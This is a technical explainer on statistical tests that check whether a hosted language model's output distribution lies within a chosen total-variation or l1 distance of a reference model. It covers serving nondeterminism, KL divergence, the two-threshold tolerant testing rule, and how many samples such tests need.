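# Testing whether a language model's output distribution is within a chosen l1 or total-variation distance of a reference

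## The question an auditor asks and the distance that answers it

Distribution testing, a field of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how many observations of an unknown random source are enough to decide whether the source has a given property. Here the property is closeness, which means that a language model's outputs follow nearly the same probability distribution as a reference model's. An auditor who tests for closeness has an interface to the audited model, a copy or description of the reference, and a measure of how far apart the two may be.

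The need for such a test usually arises with hosted models. A developer such as Meta publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and other companies run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. A customer pays for Llama 3 70B, sends a prompt and receives text. Many customers have no practical alternative, because large models need expensive hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official guide for the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which the smallest long-context deployment on the listed hardware takes 16 GPUs. The paper also points out that the model name on such a service is only the host's claim. The host may be running an older version, a cheaper model or a compressed copy, and the customer sees only the text it returns.

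One way to check a provider is to identify the model that is answering, which *Forty Questions* (2026) does from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Its method matched 92 of 96 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) to the model they claimed to serve, and one of the remaining four was a substituted model. But a provider can serve the right model in a form that behaves differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole completions and found that 11 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 differed detectably from the weights Meta had released. Their test checks whether two distributions are equal. An auditor who has to accept or reject a provider also needs a distance to measure how unequal they are.

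### A language model as a distribution over strings

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 of them for Llama 3). Given a prompt and the text produced so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The serving software draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-string token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its draws:

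P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible string. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) makes this precise with two conventions. First, every token after an end-of-string token is also end-of-string, so short and long outputs belong to the same space. Second, a decoder turns tokens into text, so the distribution a customer sees is over text, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it.

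The sampling settings must stay fixed along with the prompt, because they also change the output distribution. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax, which makes the distribution flatter or more peaked. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. The Qwen models, for example, have 151,643 tokens, and their developers recommend sampling from only the top 20. An auditor who wants to test a whole task rather than a single prompt can follow Gao and colleagues and add a distribution over prompts. The test then compares distributions of prompt-completion pairs.

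There are far too many possible strings to tabulate. At 250 tokens, which Gao and colleagues give as a typical length for long answers, Llama 3 has about 10^1,277 possible completions. Most have negligible probability, but the auditor does not know in advance which ones matter.

### Why the same weights give different distributions

Some changes are deliberate. Quantization stores weights or intermediate results in fewer bits to save memory and time, and the rounding shifts every probability a little. A provider may also fine-tune the model, or watermark its text by favouring certain tokens so that the text can be recognised later.

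Other changes come from ordinary engineering. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's forward pass contains many long sums, computed by GPU routines called kernels. The order of addition in a kernel depends partly on batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size in turn depends on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other customers' text in the same batch can affect which parts a token passes through.

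*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates the effect. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and chance should play no part. The model produced 80 different completions, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

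The drift at a single step is usually small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when four models ran on problems from a math competition in the 16-bit format BF16, the probability of the top token varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.003 to 0.006. The variation was several times smaller in FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds more finely.

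Wu and colleagues treat the object of an audit as a served model instance, which includes the weights and their version, numerical precision, and decoding and serving parameters. The reference must be specified just as carefully. Gao and colleagues counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, since both are accepted practice. A rejection shows that the served distribution differs from the stated reference, but not which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

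### The l1 distance and total variation

Take a prompt with three possible answers, a reference model, and two endpoints that claim to serve it.

| Output | Reference | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| green | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| red | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| l1 distance from reference | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| TV from reference | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The l1 distance is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. For endpoint A that is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no output in common. The total variation distance, or TV, is half the l1 distance and runs from 0 to 1:

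TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The running example accepts at endpoint A (l1 0.2, TV 0.1) and rejects at endpoint B (l1 0.4, TV 0.2), with an interval in between because serving noise makes exact equality too strict a requirement. The l1 distance is twice the TV distance, which matters when reading the literature. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, pose the problem in total variation in their abstract, state their definitions in l1, and say that they use the two interchangeably. This doesn't affect a result that ignores constant factors, but an auditor who copies a threshold of 0.2 from one scale to the other doubles or halves the distance it represents.

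The main reason to prefer TV is that it has several equivalent meanings. One is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, meaning any set of outputs. Between the reference and endpoint A, the largest difference is 0.10, on "blue" (0.50 against 0.40). For long outputs, the event might be "the code compiles" or "the answer contains a refusal". If the TV is 0.1, the probability of any such event differs by at most 10 percentage points, even for events nobody thought to check.

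TV is also the lowest probability with which paired outputs from two systems can differ, provided each system keeps its own distribution. Probabilists call such a pairing a coupling. Suppose outputs of the reference and endpoint A are paired to agree as often as possible. Both can be blue 40% of the time, green 30% and red 20%, the smaller of the two probabilities in each row, so they agree 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, the reference gives blue and the endpoint gives something else.

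Finally, TV determines how accurately anyone can guess the source of a single output. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the reference or the endpoint produces the output, and an observer who knows both distributions guesses which one did. The lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. For endpoint A, the best rule is to guess "reference" on blue and "endpoint" otherwise, which is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing at random. For endpoint B, the lowest error rate is 40%. An auditor can do much better by collecting many outputs.

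When an auditor compares distributions over prompt-completion pairs, and both systems receive prompts from the same distribution, the overall TV is the average of the TV on each prompt. An overall TV of 0.1 can therefore mean a small shift on every prompt, or output distributions that don't overlap on a tenth of the prompts and are identical on the rest.

*Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) calls total variation a very stringent measure. TV treats two completions as either the same string or different strings, so a changed comma counts as much as a changed meaning. The Feynman completions show how this matters more as strings get longer, if we compare the server that produced them with a system that has the same weights but always returns one fixed completion. If both stop after 102 tokens, and the fixed text is the one all the completions shared, the TV is 0. One token later, the TV from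 a system that always writes "Queens" is about 0.008. At the full 1,000 tokens, the most common completion appeared 78 times in 1,000, so by these counts the TV from any fixed completion is at least about 0.92 (l1 1.84). A TV figure for a language model therefore means little without the output length. Gao and colleagues use a weaker distance that compares strings position by position. It needs fewer outputs in practice, but it can be zero for two distributions that differ.

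### When a provider mixes in another model

A provider that wants to save money need not replace the model outright. It can send a share a of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model R and the rest to the genuine model P. The customer then faces the mixture Q = (1 − a)P + aR. Subtracting P from both sides leaves Q − P = a(R − P) for every output, and summing absolute values gives

TV(Q, P) = a · TV(R, P)

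The same identity holds in l1. Endpoint A could be such a mixture. If its provider sent one request in five to a model that answers green 55% of the time, red 45% and blue never, the endpoint would produce exactly the column in the table. That model is at TV 0.5 from the reference. A slightly distorted copy of the genuine model could produce the same column. No test on outputs to this prompt can distinguish the two cases, because their output distributions are identical.

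The identity also converts distance thresholds into shares of diverted requests. Two unrelated models rarely write the same long string, so on long outputs TV(R, P) is close to 1 and the distance is roughly the share of requests diverted. A test that must accept up to TV 0.1 must then tolerate a provider substituting one request in ten. If the substitute is closer, at TV 0.5, the provider can divert up to 40% of requests before the distance reaches the reject threshold of TV 0.2. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% detection when 15% of requests are diverted in simulations of mixed routing. On long outputs that share corresponds to a TV of about 0.15 (l1 0.3), which lies between the running example's accept and reject thresholds, where either answer is allowed. The method in *KBF* looks for characteristic errors of factual recall and does not measure a distance, so it can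 be more sensitive to substitution than a TV test, but it gives no bound on how far the outputs moved.

All of this assumes that whether a request is diverted does not depend on its prompt. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. The distance on the audit prompts is then zero, regardless of which model serves ordinary customers.

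### Comparison with KL divergence

Machine-learning practice more often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under Q. From the reference to endpoint A, it is about 0.021. KL(Q‖P) is generally a different number.

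KL is popular largely because it has a chain rule. The KL between two distributions over whole strings equals the sum, over positions, of the expected KL between the next-token distributions, with the preceding text drawn from P. An auditor who can read both systems' token probabilities can therefore compare them token by token along sampled outputs and add up the results. For TV, the sum of the expected next-token TVs is only an upper bound on the TV over strings, which can be much smaller. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of an exact decomposition as the technical obstacle to estimating TV for language models.

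By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small TV. For endpoint A, this gives an unusually tight bound of 0.102 against a true TV of 0.1. The converse fails because KL can be infinite even when TV is small. This happens all the time in real systems, whenever P gives some output a positive probability and Q gives it zero. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then infinite and so is the KL, however rare the output.

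Top-k truncation can make the KL divergence infinite even when the TV distance is small. Suppose the reference samples from the top 30 tokens, the endpoint samples from the top 20, and the ten extra tokens have a total probability of 0.001 at every step. The TV at a single step is then 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the reference stays within the endpoint's smaller set with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The other 39% of its outputs contain a token that the endpoint could not have produced, so the TV over whole outputs is about 0.39 (l1 0.79). The KL from reference to endpoint is infinite from the first token onward. Rounding noise can also make KL infinite between two systems that both use k = 20, if they disagree about which token ranks twentieth. Adding small made-up counts keeps KL finite, but its value then depends on the counts chosen.

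KL has an advantage over TV when distributions barely overlap, because it keeps growing while TV stays near 1 and can no longer rank them. This doesn't help an auditor with fixed thresholds at TV 0.1 and 0.2. The auditor needs a quantity they can estimate from a finite number of observations, which rules out KL because a single unseen string can make it infinite.

### What the auditor can see

How much evidence a test needs depends heavily on what the interface returns. With the weakest access, the auditor sends a prompt and receives only a complete output. The theory treats repeated outputs as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but Wu and colleagues note that caching, batching and routing a customer's session to one machine can each break that assumption.

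Some interfaces also let the auditor write the beginning of the answer and have the model continue it. The auditor can then make prefix queries, each of which returns one next token sampled after a text the auditor chose. By repeating a query, the auditor can sample the next token after the same text many times. Outputs alone almost never allow this, because a long output seldom repeats.

With logit access, an auditor can get the full vector of next-token probabilities at any prefix, and so can compute the exact probability of any string with one query per token. Clément Canonne and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) that when an auditor can look up probabilities as well as draw samples, the number of observations needed no longer depends on the number of possible outputs, which here is 10^1,277.

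When real interfaces return probabilities, the values are noisy, for the same reasons that outputs vary. Price and colleagues model the returned values as a vector that is correct on average and has a relative variance of at most σ² around the true probabilities. Exact access is the case σ = 0. A single sampled token also fits this model. Writing 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token gives a vector that is correct on average, with σ² equal to the number of possible next tokens minus one. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar instead assume that the interface returns a probability within a factor of 1 ± η of the truth and always gives the same answer for the same string. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise in Price and colleagues' model, as long as the repeats are close to independent, but it doesn't reduce the fixed error in Canonne, Pote and Sarkar's.

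An auditor seldom has the same access to both models. An auditor who runs the published weights locally can compute any probability under the reference, but the commercial endpoint may return only text. Wu and colleagues designed their audit for this situation. *API-TAIL* (2026) also addresses it, by scoring the endpoint's text under the claimed model.

### A known reference or a second unknown

Tests differ mainly in whether the auditor knows the reference distribution. In an identity test, the auditor knows it in full and has only samples from the audited model. In an equivalence test, which many papers call a closeness test, both distributions are unknown and the auditor has samples from each. Canonne, Jain and colleagues define both in a tolerant form, where the test must, with high probability, accept when the l1 distance is at most e1 and reject when it is at least e2.

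An equivalence test needs at least as many samples as an identity test with the same thresholds, because anyone who knows the reference can draw samples from it and run the equivalence test on them. An auditor who compares a cheap provider with an expensive one, or today's endpoint with last month's, knows neither distribution and so must use an equivalence test.

A reference in the form of an explicit automaton, a small machine with listed states and probabilities, fits the identity setting exactly. A local copy of a large model fits less neatly. Its weights determine the probability of every string, but the full list is too long to write out, so the auditor computes each probability as the string comes up. Many audits do not compute these probabilities at all. Gao and colleagues had Meta's weights and could have done so, but their test draws samples from the reference and treats it as a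 second unknown distribution. The same procedure works when the reference is available only through an interface.

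## Two thresholds and the undecided interval between them

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, introduced tests that must accept objects close to what they should be as well as perfect ones. Canonne, Jain and colleagues define such a test for distributions. The auditor fixes an accept threshold e1, a larger reject threshold e2 and an error probability d. The test must then

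- accept with probability at least 1 − d if the l1 distance between the audited model and the reference is at most e1;
- reject with probability at least 1 − d if that distance is at least e2.

If the distance falls in the undecided interval between e1 and e2, the tester may give either answer. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar apply the same rule to language models.

The probability 1 − d is over the random outputs that the auditor draws. With d = 0.05, the auditor rejects any given model within e1 of the reference at most 5% of the time. The probability that a rejected provider is honest is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many providers cheat.

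### Why one threshold cannot work

No test can accept every distribution below a single distance threshold and reject every distribution above it. For example, if the reference is a fair coin, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.600 is at l1 distance 0.200 from it (TV 0.100), because heads is 0.1 too likely and tails 0.1 too unlikely. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.601 is at l1 distance 0.202 (TV 0.101). A test with a single threshold at l1 distance 0.201 would have to accept the first coin and reject the second.

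After n flips, the observed share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.49/√n. To tell these two coins apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the auditor has to reduce that to about 0.0003, which takes roughly 2.6 million flips. No other analysis of the flips can lower the order of magnitude of the number needed. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the known rule for two fully specified distributions when both error probabilities equal d. The number of samples needed is proportional to log(1/d) divided by the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(P(x)Q(x)). For the two coins, that squared distance is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, and its reciprocal is about 1.9 million.

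The thresholds of the running example, l1 0.2 and 0.4 (TV 0.1 and 0.2), correspond to coins that land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.7. Telling these coins apart takes about 260 flips. The gap here is a hundred times wider and requires one ten-thousandth as many flips, because the number of flips scales with the inverse square of the gap.

With no gap between the two thresholds, no number of flips is enough. The probability that a test accepts can differ between two coins by at most the TV distance between their sequences of n flips. If the coins' probabilities of heads differ by g, that distance is at most n·g. For any n, there are coins on either side of the threshold with g so small that n·g is negligible, so a test that accepts one of them 95% of the time accepts the other almost as often. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states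 a guarantee with a single threshold, although its algorithm calls a subroutine that has two.

Inside the undecided interval, the chance of acceptance falls gradually. The table shows this for a test that flips the coin 260 times and accepts if the share of heads is between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Probability of heads | l1 distance from a fair coin | TV | Chance that the test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
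| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 52% |
| 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5% |

A provider whose model is at l1 distance 0.3 from the reference, between the two thresholds, could therefore pass the test one day and fail it the next without changing anything. Testing a language model takes far more samples than testing a coin because the model has far more possible outputs, but between the thresholds the test can likewise pass or fail.

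### From an estimate to a decision

The coin test estimates the distance and compares the estimate with the midpoint of the interval. Ron (2025) explains in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that this works with any estimator. Suppose a procedure estimates the l1 distance with an error smaller than (e2 − e1)/2, except with probability d. The auditor accepts if the estimate is at most (e1 + e2)/2 and rejects otherwise. In the running example, the error bound is 0.1 and the midpoint is 0.3. Unless the estimator misses its error bound, the test accepts when the true distance is at most 0.2, because the estimate is then below 0.3, and rejects when the true distance is at least 0.4, because the estimate is then above 0.3.

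The midpoint is a natural cut when both mistakes are equally bad. An auditor who would rather miss a bad provider than accuse a good one can raise it. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, place the cut at e1 + √(φ/α), where φ is the estimator's mean squared error and α the tolerated rate of false rejections. If β is the tolerated rate of false acceptances, the interval must be at least (1/√α + 1/√β)·√φ wide. They prove this for a Gaussian model, but the argument assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, so it applies here too. With both rates at 5%, the interval must be about nine times the estimator's root-mean-square error, so an interval of 0.2 in l1 needs a root-mean-square error of 0.022 or less. With α at 1% and β at 5%, the cut moves from 0.30 to about 0.34. These figures are cautious because the coin's errors follow a bell curve, for which an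 interval 3.3 times the root-mean-square error is enough to keep both rates at 5%.

Ron also describes the reverse construction, which uses a test to produce an estimate. On the TV scale, the auditor starts with the range from 0 to 1 and runs the test with thresholds 1/3 and 2/3. An acceptance removes the top third of the range, and a rejection removes the bottom third. After six rounds, each on the range that remains, the range is less than 0.1 wide and its midpoint is within 0.05 of the true TV. Testing and estimating are therefore nearly the same task, provided the test works for every pair of thresholds. A test that works only at e1 = 0 cannot be used for this search, and Kania and colleagues describe cases where an auditor has enough observations to test for equality but too few to estimate the distance.

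### Lowering the error probability

An error rate of 5% can be too high when most providers are honest. Suppose an auditor tests 100 providers, of which 98 are honest and within e1 of the reference, and two are beyond e2. At d = 0.05, up to about five of the honest providers fail on average, so most of the rejections may be false.

The standard way to reduce a test's chance of error is to run it several times, each time on fresh outputs, and take the majority answer. Canonne, Jain and colleagues state their results for tests that are right at least four times in five. For k runs of such a test, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a wrong majority by exp(−0.18k). Exact calculation shows that 13 runs bring the error below 1%, 21 runs below 0.1% and 31 runs below 0.01%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten more runs, so the number of runs grows in proportion to log(1/d),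 where d is the allowed probability of error.

Repeating the test and taking a majority vote does not narrow the undecided interval, because if a single run accepts a model half the time, so does the majority vote. The vote also relies on independent runs, and the runs are not independent if the provider's cache returns the same outputs again.

### When the accept threshold is zero

Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, treats standard testing as the special case e1 = 0. The test must accept an identical model and reject one at distance e2 or more, and the undecided interval contains every distance in between. Such a test may reject every model that differs at all from the reference and still meet its guarantee.

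Whether it does so depends on how the auditor sets the cutoff. A conventional significance test sets the cutoff so that a model identical to the reference would exceed it only 5% of the time. As the sample grows, random variation shrinks and the cutoff moves towards zero. For example, a coin with probability 0.501 of heads is at l1 distance 0.002 (TV 0.001) from a fair one. The conventional test rejects it 5.5% of the time after 10,000 flips, about half the time after a million, and practically always after ten million. The algorithm of Canonne, Jain and colleagues, which computes its cutoff from e2 and the number of samples, instead tolerates larger differences as the sample grows.

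Because of rounding differences, an auditor knows before collecting any data that a hosted model's output distribution almost certainly doesn't equal the reference exactly. With enough samples, a conventional test of exact equality will therefore reject every honest provider whose arithmetic differs from the reference's, so a rejection may mean only that the auditor collected a lot of data.

Statisticians have made this objection for decades against point null hypotheses, which specify a single distribution to refute. Kania and colleagues apply it to scientific discovery, where rejecting an imperfect model shows a disagreement with the data that the model's imperfections would have caused anyway. Their main example is particle physics. Physicists compare collider data with the predictions of the Standard Model, but they compute those predictions with simulators that use approximations. They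 therefore quantify how far off the predictions might be and look for larger deviations. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, ask why anyone should expect samples from exactly the uniform distribution.

With tolerance, the null hypothesis includes every distribution within e1 of the reference, so a rejection is evidence that the difference exceeds the amount the auditor agreed to ignore. The reject threshold guards against the opposite mistake of reading a failure to reject as evidence of closeness. On 20 flips, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 passes the conventional 5% test 58% of the time, although it lies at the reject threshold. A test that meets the two-threshold rule must use enough samples to reject that coin reliably.

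Tolerance makes the cutoff harder to set. For an exact-equality test, the auditor can run the test on the reference itself many times and see how the results vary. With e1 above zero, the cutoff has to hold for every distribution within e1, and for a language model nobody knows which of those is the worst case. A cutoff based on a safe upper bound will reject too rarely. Canonne, Jain and colleagues report that Balakrishnan and Wasserman singled out the design of less conservative cutoffs as an open problem. In their 2017 review, *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, Balakrishnan and Wasserman also complain that some near-optimal tests contain many unspecified constants, so a user cannot tell which cutoff gives a 5% error rate.

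### Choosing the thresholds

The accept threshold should lie above the variation that honest serving produces. An auditor can measure that variation by running the reference weights under several acceptable combinations of hardware, batch size and numerical precision, and computing the distances between the output distributions.

The auditor's copy of the reference may also be slightly off. If it lies within l1 distance r of the intended reference, a model at distance e1 from the intended reference can be as far as e1 + r from the copy, and a model at distance e2 can be as near as e2 − r. With r = 0.05, the test in the running example has to accept distances from the copy up to 0.25 and reject those from 0.35. This halves the width of the undecided interval and roughly quadruples the number of samples needed for a coin.

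The reject threshold should be no larger than the smallest change that would matter to the user. Suppose a customer cannot accept a rise of five percentage points in the share of generated code that fails to compile. Because TV distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, a model with such a rise is at least 0.05 from the reference in TV, so e2 should be at most 0.1 in l1. If the user is concerned about requests being diverted to a substitute model, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar offer a more direct way to state the thresholds. Their attribution test should accept if at least an upper percentage of the samples come from the claimed model, and reject if at most a lower percentage do. When the substitute's outputs barely overlap with the genuine model's, the running example corresponds to an upper percentage of 90 and a lower one of 80.

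Sometimes no pair of thresholds satisfies both requirements. For example, if two honest servers at temperature 0 add numbers in different orders, one might always write that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other always "New York City". Their distributions over full completions then have no output in common, and the l1 distance is 2 (TV 1), the largest possible. With an accept threshold high enough to cover this variation, the test would accept any model. The auditor has to test something else, such as shorter outputs, a higher temperature, or the rate of one particular event.

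The number of samples also limits how close e1 and e2 can be. Kania and colleagues call the smallest gap that any test can resolve with a given number of samples the critical separation. An auditor with too few samples for the gap they want must widen it, either by lowering e1, which risks rejecting honest providers, or by raising e2, which risks accepting a change that matters. The auditor should fix the thresholds before seeing the estimate, since moving them afterwards voids the guarantee.

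### Reporting a result that falls in between

The two-threshold rule always accepts or rejects, but neither answer rules out a distance between the thresholds. In the running example, an acceptance is evidence that the l1 distance is below 0.4, because the test would probably have rejected a model further away. It is not evidence that the distance is at most 0.2, since the test may also accept a model at 0.3. A rejection is evidence that the distance is above 0.2, but the model may still be closer than 0.4.

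An auditor who has an estimate of the distance should report it with its margin of error and both thresholds, along with the verdict. Suppose the estimate is l1 0.30 (TV 0.15). If the margin is 0.15, the true distance could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, which is consistent with both honest serving and a change that matters. The auditor should then report the result as inconclusive and state how many more outputs would settle it. If the margin is 0.05, the distance is between 0.25 and 0.35, which is more than the allowance for honest serving and less than the change the auditor set out to catch. This is itself a finding, and collecting more data will not turn it into a pass or a fail.

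An auditor who might collect more outputs after an inconclusive result should plan for this in advance and divide the allowed error probability d between the two attempts, for example d/2 for each. Otherwise the second attempt adds its own chance of error, and the total can exceed d.

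## How many outputs a test needs when it sees only outputs

When the interface returns only outputs, a test has to rely on how often each output occurred. The number of outputs it needs grows with the number of possible outputs. Let n be the number of possible outputs, which is finite if their length is limited, and let m be the number of outputs the auditor draws.

### Repeated outputs

Suppose the reference gives each of the n outputs probability 1/n, while the audited model gives probability 2/n to half of them and never produces the rest. Every output's probability is off by 1/n, so the l1 distance is 1 (TV 0.5). The auditor doesn't know which half is missing, and it could be any half, so a sample with no repeated outputs looks like a random selection from the full list.

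A test can detect the difference only through repeated outputs. Two draws from the reference match with probability 1/n, and two draws from the audited model match with probability 2/n. Since m draws contain m(m − 1)/2 pairs, matches become likely once m is around √n. With a list of a million outputs, 100 draws give an expected 0.005 matching pairs under the reference and 0.01 under the audited model, too few to tell the two apart. After 1,000 draws the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1. After 6,000 they are 18 and 36, and a cutoff at 26 pairs is wrong at most about 5% of the time in either case.

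Smaller distances take more outputs to detect. Suppose a model makes half of the outputs 40% more likely than the reference does and the other half 40% less likely. Its l1 distance from the reference is 0.4 (TV 0.2), and two draws from it match with probability 1.16/n, compared with 1/n for the reference. The relative excess, 0.16, is the square of the l1 distance. If the auditor expects N = m²/2n matching pairs from the reference, that count varies by chance by about √N, so the excess of 0.16N must be several times √N to be detected. For a general l1 distance e2, m must therefore be a multiple of √n/e2².

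Canonne and colleagues report an established result that order √n/e2² samples are enough to test exact equality with any known reference on a list of n outputs, and that no test can manage with a smaller order when the reference is uniform. "Order" means up to a constant factor, which can matter in practice. For n = 10⁶ and e2 = 0.4, the formula gives 6,250, while the calculation with matching pairs gives about 30,000 draws for a 5% error rate in each direction.

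### The chi-square-type statistic

Counting matches works when the reference is uniform. For other references, the classical choice is Pearson's chi-squared test of 1900, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the output's reference probability. It performs badly when there are many possible outputs. Valiant and Valiant, in *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, note that with a uniform reference over n outputs it needs order n samples, although order √n would be enough, because outputs whose expected counts are far below one add a lot of random variation.

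Canonne and colleagues use a modified statistic:

Z = Σ ((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / fᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the number of times output i occurs among m draws from the audited model, and Yᵢ is the same count for m draws from the reference. An auditor who knows the reference can generate the reference draws.

The squared difference (X − Y)² is large when the two models give an output different probabilities, p and q, but chance variation in the counts makes it positive on average even when the models are identical. This variation adds m(p + q) on average, which is also the average of X + Y. Subtracting X + Y leaves an average of m²(p − q)², which is zero when p = q.

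The subtraction also removes the noise from rare outputs. An output that occurs only once across both samples contributes 1 − 1 = 0. One that occurs twice in total, both times from the same model, contributes 4 − 2 = 2, and one that occurs once from each model contributes 0 − 2 = −2. On a long list, where few outputs occur more than twice, the numerators add up to twice the number of repeats within the two samples minus twice the number between them. If the models are identical, the two terms cancel on average.

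The divisor f controls how much each output counts. When m is below n, f is the larger of m(p + q) and 1. When m is at least n, f is the largest of n(p + q), √(mn)·|p − q| and 1. The auditor knows neither p nor p − q, so the test estimates f from a separate batch of draws. The p + q term is comparable to the random variation in the numerator, so it keeps a few frequent outputs from outweighing the rest.

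Canonne and colleagues added the |p − q| part to earlier statistics, and it matters for tolerance. For example, suppose two models are tested against a reference that is uniform over a million outputs. The spiked model moves 10% of its probability, taken evenly from all outputs, onto a single one. Its l1 distance is 0.2 (TV 0.1), so the test in our running example must accept it. The rippled model is the one above, with half of the outputs 40% more likely than in the reference and half 40% less likely. Its l1 distance is 0.4 (TV 0.2), so the test must reject it.

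Squaring exaggerates the spike. With ten million draws from each model and without the |p − q| part, Z averages about 10.5 million for the spiked model and 8.3 million for the rippled one, so any cutoff that rejects the rippled model also rejects the spiked one. Including the |p − q| part lowers the spiked model's average to about 3.7 million and leaves the rippled model's at 8.3 million. A cutoff between these averages can separate the two models, because Z varies by chance by only some tens of thousands.

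### The price of tolerance

The cost of a tolerant identity test depends on the two thresholds through the quantity r = e1/e2². Canonne and colleagues prove that order

√n/e2² + n · max(r, r²)

samples are enough, and that every test needs at least order

√n/e2² + (n/log n) · max(r, r²).

The two bounds differ by a factor of log n. The √n term is the number of outputs needed to test for exact equality, and the rest is the additional number needed to allow some distance from the reference.

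Both terms of the upper bound follow from the size of Z. When m is below n, a model at distance e2 or more gives a Z of at least about m²e2²/n. A model within e1 can give a Z as large as m·e1, and chance adds about m/√n. The far model's Z exceeds the near model's once m is above n·e1/e2², which equals n·r, and it exceeds the chance variation once m is above √n/e2². When m is above n, the |p − q| part of f limits Z for a model within e1 to about m^(3/2)·e1/√n, which is less than m²e2²/n once m is above n·r².

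The switch between r and r² comes at r = 1, where e1 = e2² and the test needs about n outputs. If e2 = 0.4, this happens at an accept threshold e1 of 0.16 in l1 (0.08 in TV). Pairs of thresholds with the same ratio e1/e2 can require very different numbers of outputs. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 give r² ≈ 1.6, while 0.02 and 0.04 give r² ≈ 156 and so require about a hundred times as many outputs.

The table uses a reject threshold of l1 0.4 (TV 0.2) and sets the list at a million outputs. Each entry is the largest term of the formula, without constants, and ranges run from the lower bound to the upper bound. The last column is for a reference that the auditor can only sample.

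| Accept threshold, l1 | TV | Samples, known reference | Samples, sampled reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,250 | 33,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 6,250 | 33,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 6,250 to 62,500 | 33,900 to 62,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 45,200 to 625,000 | 45,200 to 625,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 113,000 to 1.6 million | 113,000 to 1.6 million |

In the running example, tolerance multiplies the cost of an exact-equality test by somewhere between 18 and 250. How much this matters depends on the length of the list:

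| Possible outputs | Exact equality | Accept at l1 0.2, reject at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 28 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 230 to 1,600 |
| 10⁶ | 6,250 | 113,000 to 1.6 million |
| 10⁹ | 198,000 | 75 million to 1.6 billion |
| 10⁵¹⁸ | 10²⁶⁰ | 10⁵¹⁵ to 10⁵¹⁸ |

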